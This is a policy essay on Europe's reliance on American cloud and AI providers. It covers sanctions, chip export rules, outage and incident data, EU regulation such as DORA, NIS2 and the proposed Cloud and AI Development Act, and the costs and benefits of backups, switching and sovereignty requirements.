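In February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

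Both versions can be true, because Khan could lose his account while the rest of the court kept theirs. People still dispute who made the final decision to disconnect him. The case is good evidence that American sanctions can cause an official in Europe to lose a working service. It is much weaker evidence that Microsoft would cut off a whole institution or country, which would be a far bigger step for both the company and the US government.

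A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 affects far more computing power. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese AI lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

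That is a forecast from people close to an affected company, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. If the forecast is right, Moonshot would develop new models more slowly, but its existing ones would not necessarily stop working. A second data centre company would not help if it used the same chips and needed the same licence. The rule is an example of the United States using its control over chips to limit who can rent computing power in other countries, though it does not target Europe.

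### What the wider figures add

Individual cases cannot show whether such failures are becoming more common. Rottinger and colleagues at the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database of politically relevant attacks, counted 211 operations against EU targets in 2024 and 179 in 2025. The number of targets affected rose from 357 to 388, so the average operation affected about 2.2 targets, up from 1.7. Among attacks on critical infrastructure, the share aimed at digital providers grew by 9.5 percentage points.

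This fits the idea that attackers increasingly reach many victims through one supplier. But the average depends on how researchers count indirect victims. If they counted every municipality and region that the Miljödata attack affected, that attack would account for about half of the 2025 total; if they did not, the total omits many victims. The database also relies on public reports, and two years are too few to establish a trend. Although the average attack reached more organisations, average intensity fell from 2.8 to 2.6, and the number of operations in the two highest intensity categories dropped from 18 to 11.

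ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2025*, which covers 4,875 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025, also describes growing efforts to exploit shared suppliers. However, most of the incidents were denial-of-service attacks, and few of those by activists disrupted a service, so the total is a better measure of attackers' activity than of the harm they did.

The *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, records malicious activity affecting 32 service providers that support EU bodies. In one case, a compromised provider had access to an EU body's internal systems, and the compromise led to a significant incident. CERT-EU handled nine significant incidents that year. Attackers entered through software vulnerabilities in seven of them, and CERT-EU's main recommendation is still to patch internet-facing systems.

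None of these three organisations set out to count accidents, so their figures leave out failures like CrowdStrike's and Microsoft's. A survey by the software company Splunk, cited by CRN, attributes about 30% of downtime at large companies to cybersecurity problems, 43% to network and IT problems and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. Splunk sells tools for monitoring such problems, so its cost estimates deserve some caution, but it has less reason to distort this breakdown. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that the three largest clouds became more available on average, but their worst cases got worse.

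### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's outage was one of several that month. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) lists others at Apple, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A network fault at the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. United Airlines had a separate outage a few days later. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies' explanations pointed to separate faults. In an update of 25 November, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) added a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system to the month's events.

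Unrelated failures can cluster by chance, though people tend to look for a common cause when several happen in the same week. For illustration, if major outages happened at random and averaged one a week, the chance of four or more in a particular week would be only about 2%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 63%.

The failures may still share a cause. AI tools are finding many new vulnerabilities, and companies are rushing to patch them before attackers can use them. Rushed patches can cause faults, so outages could increase even among companies with no supplier in common. A second provider would offer little protection if it were also rushing its patches.

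## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost?

European governments and companies are trying to reduce the risk by supervising the largest providers, arranging substitutes for them, and moving sensitive work to providers that foreign governments do not control. Supervision is the most advanced of these, at least in finance.

### Supervising the providers

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets use the registers to decide which providers are critical. They consider how many financial firms rely on a provider, how important those firms are, and how easily the firms could replace it.

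In November 2025 the authorities published their first list of 19 companies. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as European companies such as SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Orange. None of the 19 mainly sells AI models, and CrowdStrike is not on the list.

One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each critical provider. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect offices and data centres, and recommend changes, for example to how the provider tests its updates. A provider that withholds documents or blocks an inspection faces a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, up to a limit of six months. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

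The authorities cannot impose this penalty on a provider that ignores their recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept them or explain why it will not, and the lead authority can make a refusal public. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or stop using the service. But a bank with no substitute would then suffer the outage the supervisor wanted to prevent, so the threat is credible only if banks can leave. European supervisors also have no power to lift American sanctions.

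Inspectors probably would not find faults that a provider's own engineers miss. Microsoft's dormant defect, for instance, had got through the company's own load tests. Inspectors are better placed to ask whether a provider has practised its recovery. Such practice might have shortened the Amazon outage of October 2025. The registers can also show that forty banks depend on the same small supplier, which no single bank could know. The critical providers pay fees that cover their oversight, while financial firms pay for their own registers, contract changes and tests.

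The NIS2 directive covers other sectors, including energy, transport and health, as well as cloud providers themselves. It requires organisations to manage the security risks in their supply chains and to give the authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But NIS2 has no EU-level team that inspects critical providers, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing it into national law. The European Commission notes that NIS2 deals with technical security and not with control by foreign governments.

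### Having somewhere else to go

DORA also requires financial firms to have an exit plan for technology services that support their critical functions. An exit plan lists the data and programs a customer would have to move, where they would go, who would do the work and how long it would take. It is cheap compared with running a second system, but it does not help a customer whose provider fails suddenly.

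A standby is faster. The customer keeps a current copy of its data on a second cloud, with a few machines running and the option to rent more. Suppose a service needs 100 machines and the standby has 20. The customer pays for 120 machines, but in an outage it must find another 80 when the failed provider's other customers are looking for machines too. Running the service on two clouds at once avoids the need to find more machines if each cloud can carry the full load, but the customer then pays for 200.

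Using two cloud providers can greatly reduce downtime if either one can run the service alone. If each cloud is down 0.2% of the time, or 17.5 hours a year, and they fail independently, both are down together for about two minutes a year. But if a customer puts its database on one cloud and its website on the other, the service is less reliable than it would be on a single cloud, because it needs both to work and is down for about 35 hours a year.

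Keeping the data the same in both places is also difficult. A bank can wait until both clouds have recorded a payment before confirming it, but this slows every payment, and a failure of either cloud can delay payments further. If the bank confirms the payment first and copies it later, it may lose the last few seconds of payments in an outage. The login system and the software that directs customers to a working cloud need their own backups.

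Lock-in also keeps customers from moving, because switching providers is costly and slow. A program written for Amazon's DynamoDB database will not run on Google's database without changes, and the customer's staff may know only Amazon's tools. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE, 2025), a Brussels think tank, also lists restrictive licences and bundled products as obstacles. The EU's Data Act requires providers to help customers leave and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. The Commission acknowledges that the Act does not bring new European providers into the market. In November 2025, it opened three investigations into the cloud market under the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms.

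Few companies could switch cloud providers quickly today. *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports a Futurum Research study in which only 2.9% of companies could move their critical cloud systems to another provider within 30 days of a cutoff. Although 66% of technology decision-makers rated digital sovereignty as critical, 47% of organisations were still at the planning stage. *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research in which most businesses said a move would take weeks or months.

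"Paralyze" is an overstatement, because a company that needs 60 days to move might get by on manual work and older systems. *Futurum Research study* (Lo, 2026) promotes the findings on the website of Red Hat, which sells software for running the same programs on different clouds and so benefits from the alarm. A 30-day move would not have helped in any of the recent accidental outages, which ended within days, but it would matter after a government order, which can last for years.

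A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller in a financial trade and covers the loss if either cannot pay. Clearing houses have a particularly strong reason to prepare, because if one stopped for a day, banks across Europe might not know how much they owed each other. Alexander (2026), in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*, reports that regulators and the industry's own risk officers see dependence on a few technology companies as a barrier to resilience. But a clearing house that divides its work between two clouds needs both to be running, so diversifying will protect it only if each cloud can take over the other's work.

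### Switching AI models

In theory, switching AI models is easier than switching cloud providers. Many companies send their requests through a small program that can pass them to a second model if the first fails to respond. The request is usually plain text, so the second model will nearly always return something, but it is hard to know whether the answer is good enough to use.

An insurer that switches models should first rerun a set of old claims with known outcomes. It should check how often the new model is right, which kinds of claims it gets wrong, and whether it treats some groups of customers worse. It also has to check that:

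- the answers arrive in the format the insurer's other software expects;
- the model uses connected tools correctly, such as the one that looks up a policy;
- it does not refuse legitimate requests, such as a question about a violent injury;
- it is fast enough, and the contract allows the insurer to send it medical data.

Any extra training the insurer gave the old model will not carry over to the new one. If the insurer searches its documents with numerical codes that the old company's software produced, it will have to produce them all again. If the new model gets 95% of 500 test claims right, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the test would reveal a large drop in quality but could easily miss a rare and expensive mistake. The insurer should do all this before an outage and repeat it whenever either company updates its model.

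Switching companies may not help after a government order. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to cut off all its non-American users from its two most advanced models overnight, according to *Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a policy brief from the International Center for Law and Economics. A copy of the same model on a different cloud would not have helped. A model from another American company would have kept working, but an order covering the whole industry would have cut it off too.

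An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, offers better protection against such orders. Once a hospital has the files on its own machines, the developer cannot switch the model off. The hospital then has to buy or rent the chips, employ people who can run the model, and protect it from intruders. ICLE objects that European and open-weight models, though good enough for many uses, are weaker than the best American ones, which could matter in defence and intelligence. That is a serious limitation for a permanent replacement but matters less for a fallback, because a weaker model that sorts patients' letters for a month may be better than none.

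### The Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would make some public bodies buy cloud services that foreign governments cannot easily interrupt. It would sort these services into four "Union assurance levels". The table is based on Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, and on Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, which gives the Commission's estimate of how many public-sector uses would need each level.

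| Level | Main requirements | Could an American company qualify? | Expected share of public-sector uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Yes, the largest generally have suitable services already | 70% |
| 2 | Staff and operations in the EU, a security certificate, and safeguards against foreign access, interruption and sanctions | Yes, if it can show that its government cannot interfere | 20% |
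| 3 | Ownership and control in the EU or in a country the Commission has approved | Only if the Commission approves the United States | 9% |
| 4 | EU control without exceptions, including control of the software, and a higher security certificate | No | 1% |

Member states would assess which public activities are important enough to need level 2 or above. A town's library catalogue might stay at level 1 while its emergency dispatch system moved to level 3. The Commission would provide guidance and, according to ICLE, could overrule an assessment it thought too lax. Public bodies would not have to meet the higher levels if no adequate service existed or the cost was disproportionate. They would also have to give bidders some credit for contributing to European technology, but the proposal suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

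The expected shares are rough because the Commission based them on discussions with only three public authorities. If they are about right, seven in ten public-sector uses could stay with an American company under rules that mostly concern where the data is stored, and storing data in Frankfurt does not stop the company from closing an account.

The Commission worries about interruptions ordered from abroad and about foreign laws that can give other governments access to European data. It also thinks buyers cannot tell which services marketed as sovereign actually are sovereign, and that an audit valid across the EU would help them. It wants European providers to reach 30% of the market by 2035, up from about 15% today. Its three scenarios for that year range from 10% to 17%. They appear to assume that the Act does not pass. If so, the Act would have to produce most of the increase.

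The bill is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it first. Parliament presented a report on it on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026), and a week later its research service still listed the bill as legislation in progress. The Commission's cost estimates assume that public bodies start moving their systems in 2030, so the law would offer little protection before then.

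The Act would also speed up permits for data centres, with the aim of tripling EU capacity within five to seven years. Separately, the EU plans AI gigafactories, very large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train and run advanced models. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, supports the Act's aims but wants its financing "secured rather than assumed".

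Gigafactories could let a European AI company keep working if American cloud providers refused to serve it. But the gigafactories will depend on the same chip designers and manufacturers as everyone else unless their operators find another source. ICLE also doubts that more computing power would be enough for European companies to catch up with the leading American labs.

### What critics say, and who pays them

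ICLE, which Google has funded in the past, accepts the goal of reducing dependence but objects to the ownership rules at levels 3 and 4. It points out that a European-owned provider still relies on foreign chips, software and finance, and can face foreign courts if it does business abroad, as the French cloud company OVH did in Canada. It adds that no certificate would have kept Anthropic's models available in June. ICLE would rather require migration plans, the ability to move between clouds, and encryption keys that only the customer holds. It would also treat allies differently from adversaries, because it expects a company in a democracy to resist an order to harm an ally, or at least to delay it in court.

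The Anthropic case counts against that last argument, because the order came from an ally and the company cut off its users overnight. Encryption keys would not have helped, since they stop others from reading data but do not keep a service running. ICLE is right that the Act would do little about access to AI models, but that is a reason to add other protections, such as open-weight fallbacks. Ownership rules could still help with email or file storage.

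Other critics think the Act is too weak. Irion and Warso (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written for the think tank Open Future, that the Act would probably preserve the status quo. Level 2 would still admit services built with American hyperscalers, and the assessment leaves out hardware. Irion and Warso want public bodies to use several providers by default.

The largest dispute is about money. According to Agence Europe, the Commission estimates that moving public systems and setting up a shared public-sector cloud would cost €820 million to €4.4 billion. A medium-sized municipality would pay about €1 million a year for five years. The Commission expects public authorities to save €21 billion to €61 billion over ten years, much of it through joint purchasing. That forecast assumes joint purchasing will grow from 2% to 20% of national purchases of cloud and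 AI services, which is optimistic for a system that does not exist yet.

ECIPE estimates the cost at €115 billion over ten years. CCIA Europe, the lobby group that commissioned the study, announced the result in *EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026). Amazon, Google and Meta funded the study through CCIA Europe, according to *Big Tech Funded a €115 Billion Warning Against Europe’s Digital Independence* (Rudra, 2026). CCIA Europe compares the figure with an upper estimate of €18 billion that it attributes to the Commission. That €18 billion presumably includes more than the costs in Agence Europe's account.

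About €80 billion of the €115 billion falls on private companies such as banks and hospitals. The Act would let the Commission extend the requirements to essential private sectors later, and ECIPE assumes that it will and that the requirements will cover a quarter of those companies' cloud work. Those costs depend on a decision the Commission has not made, although CCIA Europe calls them "not hypothetical but inevitable". Without the private costs, the estimate is about €35 billion, roughly twice the €18 billion instead of six times. ECIPE reasonably argues that rewriting software, which accounts for 69% of its total, is expensive and easy to underestimate.

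Supporters of the Act also have a commercial interest in it. Connect Europe (2026) represents European telecoms companies, which would be among those selling the services. It welcomes the Act and wants it to create "real market opportunities for European providers".

### Would a single European provider be safer?

Moving everyone from an American provider to a single European one would reduce exposure to foreign orders but, as critics of the sovereignty plans often point out, would leave a single point of failure. The attack on the Swedish supplier Miljödata showed that the failure of one European company can affect many customers at once. A smaller company may also fail more often than a hyperscaler.

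But the move could still be worthwhile, because outages and orders differ so much in length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American provider has a 2% chance each year of a three-day outage and a 1% chance of an order that cuts off its customers for 100 days. The European provider has twice the chance of an outage, 4%, but only a 0.1% chance of an order. The expected loss per year is:

American: 0.02 × 3 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.06 days

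European: 0.04 × 3 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.22 days

The European provider fails more often, but its customers lose far fewer days on average. This result depends on the chance of an order, which nobody knows. If the American provider's chance were below about 0.07% a year, and the European provider's were still a tenth of that, customers would lose more days on average by moving than by staying.

The objection also assumes that there would be only one European provider. The Act does not require that, though it could happen at level 4 if very few companies met the requirements. Spreading customers over five European providers would stop one failure from taking down every hospital at once, but each hospital would still depend on one company unless it had a working standby. For most uses the standby could be American, which would protect against both a European company's faults and an American order.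 For the most sensitive uses it could not, because public bodies' backups would also have to meet the required level. A level 4 service would therefore need two European providers that do not share the same weaknesses.

The table compares how much each remedy would help against the four ways a provider can fail its customers. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured the remedies against each other.

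| What goes wrong | Supervision | Substitutes | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault at the provider | Some help, through better testing and recovery | Strong, if the substitute is ready and does not share the fault | Little, unless it adds independent providers |
| Attack on the provider | Some help, through security checks | Strong against a shutdown, none against data theft | Little, since attackers target European companies too |
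| Government order or withdrawal of access | Almost none | Strong, if the order does not reach the substitute | Strong for cloud services at levels 3 and 4, weak for chips and AI models |
| The same AI error everywhere | Little so far | Partial, since different models often make the same mistakes | Little, since a European model can be wrong too |
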